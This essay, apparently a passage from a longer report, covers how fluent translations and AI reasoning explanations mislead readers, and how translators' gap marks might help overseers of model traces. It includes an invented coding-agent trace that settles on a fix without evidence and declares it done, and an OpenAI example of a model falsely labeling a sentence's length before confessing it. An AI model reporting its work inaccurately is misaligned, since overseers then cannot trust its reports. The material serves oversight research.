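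*Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018) recounts how the field's main annual competition used these scores. The organizers dropped them after 2007 because the judges disagreed too much. When they made direct scoring the official method again in 2017, they kept only adequacy, since the two scores tended to rise and fall together. Martindale and Carpuat suspect that judges asked about adequacy were partly scoring fluency.

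Fluent mistranslations can have serious consequences. Martindale and Carpuat mention a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested in 2017 because Facebook had translated "good morning" as "attack them". To find out how such errors affect trust, they showed 89 people in the United States five machine translations of news passages, each followed by a human translation. The fourth machine translation was good for one group, clumsy for another and misleading (fluent but inaccurate) for the third.

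Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after people saw the clumsy translation. It fell by only 0.21 after they saw the misleading one, a drop the researchers couldn't distinguish from the change in the group that saw a good translation. Trust in the misleading translation itself didn't fall even after people read the human version that contradicted it.

This was a pilot study with one example of each error, and the comparison wasn't quite fair. Half of the people who saw the clumsy translation got a two-option question about its meaning wrong, which is what guessing would produce, so they had good reason to trust it less. The researchers also didn't check whether the third group noticed the contradiction, and that group started with a better opinion of machine translation than the others. Still, the result fits Venuti's untested assumption about readers.

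### "Intoxicado"

A single familiar-looking word can have the same effect. *Tool Helps Hospital Staff Improve Communications for Patients with Limited English Skills* (Clancy, 2012), a column for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the case of Willie Ramirez, an 18-year-old who developed a sudden headache in 1980 and arrived at a Florida hospital in a coma. His family told the emergency doctor in Spanish that they thought he was "intoxicado". Among Cubans the word can mean ill from something one ate or drank, and Ramirez had been to a fast-food restaurant that day. The doctor took it to mean "intoxicated" and treated him for a drug overdose.

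Ramirez was in fact bleeding in the brain. *Legal Risks of Ineffective Communication* (Van Kempen, 2007) reports that almost three days passed before a neurological test revealed the bleeding. He lost the use of his arms and legs and later received a settlement of more than $71 million.

Nobody had asked for an interpreter. Clancy explains that Ramirez's 15-year-old girlfriend was giving the doctor some information in English, and that the family, who knew he didn't use drugs, were reluctant to contradict a doctor. (A version of the story from Michigan Public (2014) blames an interpreter for the mistake, but Clancy and Van Kempen both describe hospital staff who misunderstood the word by themselves.)

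The word was only one of the causes. The doctor also relied on a physical examination, and the family's own theory about food was wrong, so a correct translation wouldn't have given him the diagnosis, though it would have removed one reason to stop looking for it. He might have sent for help if he hadn't recognized the word, but "intoxicado" looked like one he already understood.

Untrained interpreters can create the same false sense of security. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review, summarizes a 2012 study of 57 visits to a children's emergency department. "False fluency", in which the interpreter uses a wrong or nonexistent word, made up about 14 percent of professional interpreters' errors and 32 percent of untrained interpreters' errors. About 22 percent of the untrained interpreters' errors were clinically significant, compared with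 12 percent for professionals and 20 percent when there was no interpreter.

### Longer explanations

People reading an AI explanation usually have no one with them who knows better. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how people judge answers from the explanation alone. They asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the chance that a model's answer to an exam or trivia question was right. In the main comparison, the model gave a long explanation, a short one or just a sentence stating its confidence. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations were typically 115 words and the short ones 34.

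People were most confident after a long explanation, less confident after a short one, and least confident after the single sentence. To test whether this confidence was informative, the researchers paired right answers with wrong ones and counted how often a person had rated the right one more likely to be correct. Guessing would score 50 percent. People scored 54 percent with long explanations and 57 percent with the single sentence, so the extra text raised their confidence but didn't improve their judgment.

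Those scores are low partly because the researchers had the models express certainty or doubt regardless of the models' actual confidence. People scored about 60 percent with ordinary explanations. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored 75 to 78 percent, so the explanations didn't convey useful information that was available.

The models are now old, and most of the participants knew little about the exam subjects. When participants overruled a model, their answers were right 33 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for the model answers they rejected. The models wrote these explanations after choosing their answers, so the study doesn't show how people respond to a chain of thought.

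### Judging an answer with the reasoning in view

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used real traces. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and showed each one eight of DeepSeek-R1's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. One group saw only the answers, and the other four groups each saw a different kind of explanation as well.

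| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgments correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

People who saw a trace accepted more of the right answers and no more of the wrong ones. This doesn't support the claim in the paper's abstract that traces, like one-sided arguments, make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right. Each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so a difference of seven points between two groups could easily be due to chance. The harm from one-sided arguments and the benefit from two-sided ones are therefore equally uncertain.

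The participants' ratings are more worrying. Palod and colleagues asked whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. People said yes for 83 percent of the one-sided arguments and 56.5 percent of the traces. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could hardly report how R1 got there. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted the answer 87 percent of the time and judged correctly 56 percent of the time. When they didn't, they accepted 36 percent of the answers and judged 67 percent correctly. (Some people may have decided that the answer was right first and then been kinder to the trace.)

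Palod and colleagues also describe two earlier studies. In the 2025 study, explanations made people rely more on answers, whether they were right or wrong. In the 2024 study, people who saw one explanation at a time found answers with unfaithful explanations as trustworthy as answers with genuine ones, much as Jacovi and Goldberg would have predicted.

Readers notice some flaws when asked to look. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 online workers one chain of reasoning about whether the behavior in a pictured situation was morally acceptable. The researchers had planted errors in many of the chains. Workers reported an error in 69 percent of chains with a contradiction, 66 percent with an invented detail and only 39 percent with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5 percent of the chains that had none, so some of the 39 percent were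 probably lucky guesses.

Omissions were also the most common flaw Park and colleagues found in the unaltered reasoning of six models. An omission leaves no odd sentence for a reader to notice. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" made workers less likely to report errors of any kind, though it didn't change how much they said they trusted the system.

The paper's claim that people trust a verdict they agree with "regardless of flaws" goes too far, because average trust fell from 3.23 out of 7 for sound reasoning chains to 2.33 for contradictory ones. The choice of moral questions also limits the result, because a worker who already has an opinion about the behavior may not care about the model's reasoning. That is less likely with a question about a drug dose.

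Overseers also want to know which parts of a trace led to later parts. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell this from reading the trace. They deleted one sentence at a time from traces for easy mathematics problems, had the model rewrite a later sentence and noted whether its meaning changed. They then asked 80 university graduates to pick, from four earlier sentences, the one whose removal had changed the later one.

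The graduates were right 29 percent of the time, where guessing gives 25 percent, and nobody reached 50 percent. People who had a scientific background, had experience of reasoning models or took longer did no better. Accuracy did vary by model. It was 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21 percent, worse than guessing, on Qwen3-32B's.

The test may be harsher than necessary. In the paper's main example, the decisive sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Without it, the model would next have written about what to find first, rather than about the length of a sprint. A reader who ignores that sentence misses something about how the model writes, but can still follow the arithmetic. The problems were also so easy that the models solved every one, and traces tend to matter least on easy questions.

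A good explanation should help people predict what a model will do next. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, with and without its explanations. The explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but raised their accuracy only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. With so few people, the two-point gain in accuracy may be due to chance.

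### Doctors

None of these participants had special training in the subject. Trained readers can be misled too, even though they have more knowledge to check an explanation against. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors. In another study, AI recommendations with a built-in bias made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and showing the clinicians visual explanations didn't solve the problem.

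In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) studied 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer with passages from medical sources, judged whether the passages supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent, as the physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

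When the system was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians who saw no support for the system's answer in the passages kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought a passage supported the system did so in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues didn't randomly assign who would see support. Physicians already drawn to the system's answer may have read the passages more generously. The passages were also quotations from medical literature, so the study is weak evidence of how doctors would read a model's reasoning trace.

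Sources can also make lay readers overconfident. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people checking facts were often confident when they were wrong, more so after reading retrieved passages than after reading a model's explanation.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on professional overseers, such as the staff who review suspicious traces at an AI company. They may be more skeptical than the people in these studies because they expect to find problems, and more tired because they read so many traces. Doctors are only a rough substitute, since they are trained in medicine, not in how models write. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) adds that experiments isolate one cue at a time, while people in real conversations meet many at once. It also notes that records of those conversations seldom show what anyone believed or decided afterwards.

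### Traces that are too hard to read

Overseers would not necessarily be safer with the raw text. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), four groups each rated one kind of reasoning text. When asked whether they could follow each step without confusion, people gave DeepSeek-R1's traces a typical rating of 3.46, compared with 4.54 for summaries of those traces and 4.84 for program-generated step-by-step solutions known to be correct. The raw traces also took more effort to read and caused more frustration.

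Experienced users also have difficulty following reasoning traces. *When the Chain Breaks* surveyed nine frequent users of reasoning models and gave them a trace with errors to diagnose. They described it as too long, repetitive and badly organized. Four said they couldn't connect the conclusions to the premises because the model kept correcting itself and changing direction. Several fell back on web searches or what they already knew, so they were checking the facts without much help from the trace.

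The researchers then built a tool that draws a trace as a diagram, links each step to the ones it depends on and marks likely errors in red. Sixteen other people tried it and rated it 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps. But no group worked from plain text, so there is no baseline for measuring how much the diagram helped. People also still need to check the automatic marking. On 13 test traces, it caught about 80 percent of the wrong steps, but around 70 percent of the steps it marked were correct.

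Easier text doesn't necessarily lead to better judgments either. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people given the summary did slightly worse than people given the raw trace. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there was no sign that the more readable summary helped more. However, people could attempt that study's problems in a few minutes, and a reader faced with a trace many times longer might give up.

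One of the 16 people who tried the diagram, a doctoral student in machine learning, used it to find an error in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. The model had been asked how many at bats a certain Yankees player had in 1977. Early in the trace it recalled some statistics and added "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated them as fact, although the model had found no new evidence, and the final answer depended on them. The student found the doubt by following the diagram's links back from the answer. Someone skimming the raw trace could well have missed it, and a tidy summary could easily have kept the statistics and left out the doubt.

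## How do translators and interpreters mark what they could not translate?

Translators and editors have tried for centuries to show readers which words their doubts concern. They use gap marks, which show where they left something out, added something, guessed or gave up. These marks can appear in a fluent, domesticated translation as well as in a deliberately foreign one.

### Words the translator added

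Hebrew and Greek often omit words that English needs, especially "is" and "are". In the 1530s Sebastian Münster, a Hebrew scholar in Basel, translated the Hebrew Bible into Latin, setting the words he added in a different typeface. Specht's *The Use of Italics in English Versions of the New Testament* traces the practice from Münster to the Geneva Bible of 1560 and the King James Bible of 1611. Modern printings of the King James Bible italicize added words, as in "I *am* the LORD thy God", where the Hebrew has no verb. Translators of ordinary prose usually put additions in square brackets, as in "He [the king] refused."

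Most printings of the King James Bible don't explain the italics, and people normally use italics for emphasis. In Specht's example, an old prophet tells his sons to saddle the ass, and the text continues, "And they saddled *him*." Stressing the last word makes the sentence mean that the sons saddled their father. According to Specht, even theology students sometimes take the italicized words for the most important ones.

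Editors have never agreed on which words to mark. *Chapters, Verses, Punctuation, Spelling, and Italics in the King James Version* (Jackson, Judd and Seely, 2006) reports that John 11 had no marked words in 1611, 15 in a 1638 edition and 19 in a 1979 edition. Presumably the 1611 translators had added most of those words too but didn't think them worth marking.

Editors also used the same italics to mark doubt about the original text. In the first letter of John, the King James Bible italicizes a clause about people who acknowledge the Son, because the Greek text behind the translation lacked it. Older manuscripts have the clause, and a copyist had probably skipped a line. Later editions also italicize "as though he heard them not" in John's Gospel, a phrase scholars now think a copyist added. Readers therefore see the same type on a genuine clause, a spurious one and a verb the translators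 supplied, such as "am".

Specht thinks translators should stop italicizing the words they supply. He cites an estimate that 75 to 90 percent of the King James italics are worthless, and argues that words the English needs for its meaning are part of the translation, not additions to it. He is convincing about "am", but some of the other italics mark an interpretation. Where one verse has "Hereby perceive we the love *of God*", the Greek has only "love". Specht believes the extra words distort the passage, which he thinks is about what love is. The italics at least let a reader without Greek see that somebody supplied "of God" and try the sentence without it.

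He also points out that nobody has invented a way to mark Greek words that translators leave out, such as many of the definite articles. The italics used for added words don't work here, because an omitted word leaves nothing on the page to italicize.

### Damaged texts and doubtful meanings

Editors of ancient inscriptions mark missing words, because they can often see how much of the stone has broken off. In 1931 a group of them met at Leiden in the Netherlands and agreed on a common set of signs, now called the Leiden conventions. Suppose a Roman tombstone gives someone's age as a number beginning with X, for ten.

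| Printed text | What the editor means |
|---|---|
| X[.] | One letter is lost, and I won't guess it |
| X[V] | One letter is lost, and I think it was V |
| XṾ | The second letter is damaged, and I read it as V from the context |
| X⟨V⟩ | The mason forgot to carve the V |
| X{V} | The mason carved a V that doesn't belong |

With one letter missing, the person could have been 11, 15, 20, 40 or 90. An English translation that reads "aged 15" would fit three of these lines, and its reader couldn't tell a clear number from a restored one. The signs work well for people who have learned them, but others may well think the square brackets mark an explanation the translator added. Here they enclose letters that the editor believes were once on the stone.

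When all the letters survive but make no sense, editors of classical texts put daggers around the words that they think a copyist garbled and that they can't repair, as in "she gave him †bread of tower† and sent him home". Translators of birth certificates and other official documents write "[illegible stamp]" when they can't read a stamp, rather than guess which office it came from.

Even a complete and correct text can contain a word nobody understands. In Genesis, Jacob gives his son Joseph a garment that the King James Bible calls "a coat of many colours". The New Revised Standard Version translates it as "a long robe with sleeves" and, in a footnote, gives the traditional wording and notes that the meaning of the Hebrew is uncertain.

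The King James translators also used such notes. Their Old Testament has 6,637 marginal notes, 4,111 of which give a more literal version of the original. In their preface, *The Translators to the Reader* (1611), they answer critics who feared that showing uncertainty would weaken the authority of scripture. They explain that some words occur only once in the Bible, so translators cannot compare them with other passages, and that the Jews themselves disagreed about the names of certain birds, beasts and precious stones. They argue that wise readers would rather have "their judgments at liberty" than be tied to one reading when the other may be right. They also assure readers that the doubtful passages never concern salvation, although it is hard to be sure of that when the meaning is in doubt.

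The King James translators also say in their preface that they chose not to use the same English word every time for the same Hebrew or Greek one, so "purpose" in one verse might be "intent" in another. The margins don't mark these variations, so a reader who skips the preface, or whose copy leaves it out, has no way to know that two English words may stand for one word in the original. Schleiermacher later asked translators to render important terms consistently.

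The Scottish scholar James Moffatt left a clause out of his translation of Paul's first letter to the Corinthians and explained in a footnote that its text and meaning were "beyond recovery". The clause is a few Greek words that mean, roughly, "not beyond what is written". The King James Bible has "not to think of men above that which is written", and the Revised Standard Version has "to live according to scripture". Specht finds the first unwarranted and the second too free. Moffatt's sentence is the least satisfying of the three to read, but only his readers can tell from the page that there is a problem.

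### Thick translation

Translators sometimes understand a word but have no English word for it. They can borrow the foreign word, explain it in the text (a gloss) or add a note. Kwame Anthony Appiah's *Thick Translation* (1993) discusses proverbs in Twi, a language of Ghana. The full essay, reprinted in Venuti's *The Translation Studies Reader* (2012), begins with a proverb about a matter that troubles the Akan people but that the people of Gonja "take to play the brékété drum".

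Appiah uses all three methods here. He keeps the word "brékété", explains in a note that the drum accompanies dancing, and adds the word "drum", which appears to have no separate equivalent in the Twi sentence. In the King James Bible, that added word would be in italics.

A reader who knows all this still doesn't know what the proverb is for. Appiah imagines using it in an argument with his father about whether it matters that he doesn't want to go to church one Sunday. His father would recognise it as a proverb and know he was meant to work out its point, that people can have quite different attitudes to the same thing, rather than take it as a statement about drums. Another proverb compares toothache, debt and stomach ache, and debt comes out best. The list seems arbitrary in English, but the Twi words are "kaka", "éka" and "ayafunka", and a note explains that proverbs of this kind play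 on similar sounds.

Appiah calls a translation "thick" when its notes and glosses place the text "in a rich cultural and linguistic context". He adapted the term from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's "thick description" and had teaching in mind. Someone who reads the drum proverb quickly will probably think it quaint, but a student who works through the notes has to reconstruct why a sensible person would say it. Appiah hopes this will lead to "genuinely informed respect" for other people instead of an easy tolerance that pays them no attention.

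Translators have to choose which context to provide, however many notes they write. Appiah thinks no translation of a literary text can be perfect, because there is no fixed list of the text's important features. He also thinks students in Africa and the United States would need different treatments of the same proverbs. *Glossing Africa*, in The New York Review of Books, reports that African writers discuss among themselves whether to include a glossary, explain words within the text or explain nothing, and that publishers often vet the glossaries.

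### Speaking for a witness

Interpreters can't add footnotes to speech, and listeners often have to act immediately on what they hear. A judge who hears a witness through an interpreter is in much the same position as an overseer reading a rendering, because the judge has to decide whom to believe, usually without understanding the original.

American courts therefore allow interpreters very little freedom. Under U.S. Courts standards, they must keep the speaker's level of language "without altering, omitting, or adding anything", even when the speaker uses slang or sounds pompous. *Florida Court Interpreter Rule 14.310* also requires them to preserve apparent misstatements and ambiguities. Fairfax County, Virginia, uses a code under which interpreters are to convey a speaker's emotional emphasis without acting it out.

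Suppose a lawyer asks a Spanish-speaking witness where she was when she heard a shot, and she answers, "Yo, no, en la cocina, bueno, no sé, estaba saliendo con él." A faithful interpreter would say, "Me, no, in the kitchen, well, I don't know, I was going out with him." A helpful one might say, "I was leaving the kitchen with him." The second version is clearer, but it drops "I don't know" and takes "going out with him" to mean leaving, when she may have meant that he was her boyfriend.

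A court wants interpreters to preserve a muddled answer because the muddle may be evidence. The witness may be lying, frightened, ill or unsure, or may not have understood the question. Lawyers can find out by asking more questions, but only if they hear that something is wrong. If the interpreter tidies the answer, the jury judges the witness partly on the interpreter's changes. The changes can also be hard to correct later, because the official transcript usually contains only the English.

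Even small changes by an interpreter can affect what jurors think of a witness. The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson played mock jurors recordings of a witness testifying in Spanish through an interpreter. In one version the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address, such as "sir", and in the other she left them out. Jurors who heard the polite version thought the witness more competent, intelligent and trustworthy, although the facts in the testimony were the same.

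English can preserve the ambiguity of "going out with him", but not every ambiguity. The Spanish "Llevaba su chaqueta" leaves open whether a man or a woman was wearing the jacket and whose jacket it was, and an interpreter has to choose in order to produce a natural English sentence. Under Florida's rule, interpreters who meet such a problem should ask the court's permission to explain it. The judge then knows about the ambiguity and can have someone ask the witness to resolve it.

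Interpreters also need to separate their own words from the witness's. They speak in the first person as the witness, so they refer to themselves as "the interpreter". An interpreter who realizes she said "mother" where the witness said "aunt" will announce that the interpreter wishes to correct the record. The federal, Florida and Fairfax rules all require interpreters to correct any mistake they discover during the proceeding.

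Medical interpreters have similar duties but more freedom. According to the *National Standards of Practice for Interpreters in Health Care* (2005) from NCIHC, a national council of American medical interpreters, the aim of accuracy is for everyone to know "precisely what each speaker has said". The council is now revising its standards, and its draft guidance, *Supplements*, tells interpreters to respect pauses and hesitations, make clear when they are speaking for themselves, and admit when something such as tiredness is affecting their work. It also tells them to ask the patient to explain any word that can mean different things in different places. An interpreter who followed that advice would have asked Willie Ramirez's family what they meant by "intoxicado".

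The draft guidance also lets interpreters raise their own concerns. In one example, an interpreter asks the doctor whether it is safe for a patient to take two blood thinners. She then interprets her question for the patient, so that both know what she said and that it came from her. In another, an interpreter conveys a surgeon's rudeness to the patient. She later asks the patient whether to mention it to the surgeon, and the patient says no, because what matters is the surgeon's skill.

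NCIHC's *Introduction to the Revised Code* says interpreters should judge what will work best in each situation instead of obeying rigid rules. That may well suit a hospital, where everyone is supposed to want the patient to get better. It would be riskier in a trial, where the two sides want different outcomes and an interpreter aiming for a good result would have to decide which side's result to favor. Conference interpreters have even more freedom, and U.S. Courts guidance notes that they often adjust a speech.

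These codes describe what interpreters ought to do, but the study of emergency department visits showed that even professionals sometimes make mistakes that matter to a patient's care.

### Do readers use the marks?

Literary translators disagree about notes. Nabokov wanted footnotes that rose up the page like skyscrapers, while the French editor and translator Dominique Aury called the footnote the translator's shame. Her side has a good case. Russian readers in Pushkin's time didn't have to stop for an explanation of the donkey joke in *Onegin*, and a joke that needs a footnote is seldom funny. A translator can often put the explanation in the sentence instead, as in "the brékété, a drum for dancing".

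Adding an explanation to the text without marking it is often the better choice for a novel. But readers can't tell that the translator added it, so they can't question it. This matters little to someone reading for pleasure but may matter a good deal to someone using the text as evidence.

Notes also give the annotator a chance to argue. Jackson and colleagues explain that the Geneva Bible had abundant notes, some of which contained Calvinist ideas that King James and his advisers disliked. The king's translators were told to write marginal notes only to explain Hebrew or Greek words, which left less room for such ideas.

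Readers seem to use explanations when they need them. In a 2020 review of 42 studies, Akifumi Yanagisawa and colleagues found that language learners picked up more new words from texts with glosses than from texts without. But these readers wanted to learn the words, and the glosses supplied the meanings. A note that marks uncertainty only gives readers a reason to be careful, which those in a hurry may not welcome.

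Marks may also make readers trust the unmarked text too much. If a page has two footnotes about uncertain Hebrew, readers may assume the translators were sure of everything else. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found a similar effect with news headlines in 2020. When some false headlines carried a warning, people rated the unmarked false ones as slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. The effect disappeared when some true headlines were marked as verified, probably because readers could no longer take a missing warning to mean that a headline had passed a check. The experiment did not test translations, but translators have the same problem, because they almost never mark the passages they have checked and found sound.

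They also can't mark a problem they don't notice. The doctor who treated Ramirez thought he knew what "intoxicado" meant, so he saw no gap to report. Berman was presumably just as sure when he misstated the mother tongue of Schleiermacher's readers. An interpreter's duty to correct mistakes likewise covers only the mistakes she notices. Florida's rule also directs interpreters to consider any challenge to their work objectively, but someone else in the courtroom has to know enough Spanish to raise one.

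## How could an account of model reasoning mark its own gaps?

A model that summarizes a trace could use gap marks much as translators do. To compare a marked summary with other renderings, take an invented trace. A coding agent has to find out why a test of a sales report fails in about one run in ten, and fix the cause. (UTC is the standard reference time, and a lock is meant to stop two programs from writing to a file at once.)

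1. timezone bug, surely. test uses utc, report uses local
2. so put report on utc
3. check config. server runs on utc, so local = utc anyway. hm
4. and it fails 1 run in 10, any hour. doesn't look like timezone
5. maybe two jobs write the same file? the lock comes after the open, odd
6. report date is skinny there though
7. change report to utc
8. ran test 5 times, all pass
9. not sure 5 is enough. done

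The agent settles on a cause and a fix before it checks anything. Lines 3 and 4 are evidence against that cause, and line 5 contains another possible cause that the agent never returns to. If the server already runs on UTC, the fix probably changes nothing.

### One trace, three versions

A fluent summary might read:

> The agent investigated why the test sometimes failed and found that the test used UTC while the report used local time. It switched the report to UTC, then ran the test five times to confirm the fix.

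A close version writes the notes out in sentences but keeps their order and the odd word:

> It's surely a timezone bug. The test uses UTC and the report uses local time, so I should put the report on UTC. I'll check the configuration. The server runs on UTC, so local time is UTC anyway. Hm. And the test fails one run in ten, at any hour, which doesn't look like a timezone problem. Maybe two jobs write to the same file? The lock comes after the file is opened, which is odd. The report's date is skinny there, though. I'll change the report to UTC. I ran the test five times and it passed each time. I'm not sure five is enough. Done.

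A marked summary is selective, like the first version, but gives line numbers and uses square brackets to show where it departs from the trace:

> The agent switched the report to UTC (lines 2 and 7) [order changed: it chose this fix before checking anything] [link supplied: because] the report's date was "skinny" [uncertain term: perhaps "has no timezone"] (line 6). It had noticed that the server already runs on UTC (line 3). [Left out: a doubt about the cause and another possible cause (lines 4 and 5).] The test then passed five times, but the agent wasn't sure five was enough (lines 8 and 9).

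| What an overseer might ask | Fluent summary | Close version | Marked summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent check before choosing a fix? | Apparently yes | No | No |
| Does anything count against its diagnosis? | No sign of it | Yes, two facts | Yes, one fact and a pointer to another |
| Did it consider another cause? | No sign of it | Yes, and dropped it | Yes, with a pointer to the line |
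| What does "skinny" mean? | The word is gone | Unclear | Unclear, with a guess |
| Do five passes settle the matter? | Apparently yes | The agent doubts it | The agent doubts it |

An overseer with only the fluent summary would probably approve the change. The agent's doubt in line 9 is reasonable, because a test that still fails one time in ten will pass five times in a row about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). It would have to pass 29 times in a row to bring that probability below 5 percent. An overseer who knows about the doubt can run the test again.

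The close version is the most informative of the three here, but it is longer than the trace, and overseers are unlikely to want one for a trace of 20,000 words. A summary of a trace that long omits thousands of things, too many to mark individually. The summarizer has to decide which omissions matter, so an overseer who relies on the marks also relies on that judgment.

### Links to the full text

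Line references are the best tested of these marks, though mostly on other kinds of text. Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) tried them on medical notes in *Traceable Text*. GPT-4 summarized each note, split the summary into claims and matched each claim to a passage in the note. When readers pointed at a claim, the software highlighted the matching passage.

Twenty people answered questions about the notes, with and without these links. Some of the summaries contained real mistakes by GPT-4, and the researchers wrote questions that required readers to notice them. People got 70 percent of these questions right with links and 12.5 percent without. With links, they also took less time, 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9, but felt no more confident. When experts had already corrected the summaries, the difference in accuracy was smaller, 90 percent with links and 75 percent without, and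 could be due to chance.

Readers could also hold down a key to highlight every passage in the note linked to the summary. Any passage that stayed unhighlighted was missing from the summary, so the same links can mark omissions. In the invented example, lines 4 and 5 would stay unhighlighted.

Although the notes were only about 300 words long, clinicians who checked 159 of the links found just 129 completely correct. GPT-4 also made the links after writing the summary, so they show which passage supports a claim, which may not be the passage that led GPT-4 to write it.

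*ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to real reasoning traces. A second model divided DeepSeek-R1's traces into phases and summarized each phase, and readers could click through to the original steps. Eighteen people each read three traces, one as plain text and one in each of two visual layouts. They described the model's strategy somewhat better with the layouts, typically scoring 1.5 out of 2, compared with 1 for plain text. They were no better at judging whether the answer was right, but the problems were so easy that nearly everyone judged correctly anyway.

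The layouts helped some readers notice that the model had reached its answer early. When asked where the model became confident, four people using the layouts chose a step in its first attempt at a solution, well before the step the researchers had counted as correct. One remarked that the model had solved all three problems by the end of its second phase. In one of the traces, 88 percent of the steps were classed as checking and refinement. But the layout that put the phases on a timeline did worst on this question, with 8 of 18 people choosing the researchers' step, compared with 11 for plain text. Showing readers the order of events evidently doesn't guarantee that they will interpret it as the designers expect.

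*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger study, in which 125 people looked for planted errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. They succeeded 73.5 percent of the time with plain text and 85.6 percent with a diagram connecting each quantity to the ones it came from. The solutions had only four to seven steps. Nine-tenths of the solutions in the pool contained an error, so people had more reason to be suspicious than most overseers do.

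Readers may also trust a link without following it. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites evidence that citations can increase trust even when they barely support a claim.

### Highlighting doubtful words

Machine translation researchers have tested marks on single words. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 professional translators to correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some saw no highlights. The others saw highlights on words that a trained error detector had flagged, words for which the translation model's uncertainty was high, or words that at least two of three other professionals had changed.

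The researchers had also planted 13 serious errors, such as a reversed negation. Translators who saw highlights corrected 16 to 20 percent more of these errors than translators who didn't, but the highlights didn't consistently make anyone faster. Most translators said the highlights hadn't helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed, and some called them a distraction. Even the highlights based on other professionals' corrections weren't popular, so better error detection may not be enough to make highlighting words useful.

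People who can't read the original have a harder time. In *Should I Share this Translation?*, Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 advice were safe to pass on to a neighbor. Participants judged each translation first without help, then with one of four kinds of help.

| Help | Final judgments correct |
|---|---|
| Highlighted errors | 64.7% |
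| A model's explanation of the translation's quality | 69.3% |
| Back-translation into English | 71.6% |
| Table of questions and answers | 76.5% |

Only the highlights did not significantly improve on people's first judgments. They marked the Spanish words, which these readers couldn't interpret. An overseer who sees "skinny" in red has much the same problem.

For the table, a model wrote questions about the English original and answered each twice, once from the original and once from the back-translation. A different color showed readers where the answers disagreed. Developers could adapt this method to traces, although this use would be new and untested. For example, the question "What else could have caused the failure?" would get the answer "two jobs writing to the same file" from the invented trace and no answer from the fluent summary.

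### Showing uncertainty

A mark of uncertainty can make readers check less carefully, though it should do the opposite. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with a model's answers, half of which were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw how uncertain the model was about the whole answer, each step in its argument or each word.

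For the word marks, the researchers used the probability p that the model had given each token it wrote. The uncertainty of a word was

u = 1 − exp(average of log p over the word's tokens)

If a word has two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, u is 0.4. The software colored words a darker red as u rose.

People who saw the word marks agreed with the model 73.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.4 percent for people who saw no marks. People who saw uncertainty for each step agreed about as often as people who saw no marks, but they checked less. They clicked on the model's links for an estimated 32 percent of questions instead of 56 percent, and searched the web for 25 percent instead of 34 percent. No kind of mark made people's final answers significantly more accurate.

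Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that step marks may have seemed informative enough to make outside checks unnecessary. That would be reasonable if the marks were accurate, but models are often confident when they are wrong. The questions were also hard for people with no medical training, so better marks might not have improved their answers much.

The word formula measures how expected a word was, not whether a claim is true or a reader will understand it. If a model habitually uses "skinny" in a private sense, the word may have a high probability and get no mark.

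Villavicencio and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which people relied less on wrong answers when they began "I'm not sure, but...". Impersonal statements of uncertainty were less effective. A summarizer might therefore do better to keep the agent's "not sure 5 is enough" than to replace it with a general warning.

### Confessions

Developers can also train a model to report its own failings. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, it receives a further instruction to write a separate report, called a confession. The model has to list the instructions it should have followed, judge whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult decisions.

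During training, a second model scores the confession for honesty. This score is separate from the reward for the answer, so the model does not lower that reward by admitting that it cheated. In OpenAI's example, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It labeled its first sentence "(12)", although the sentence had 11 words. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

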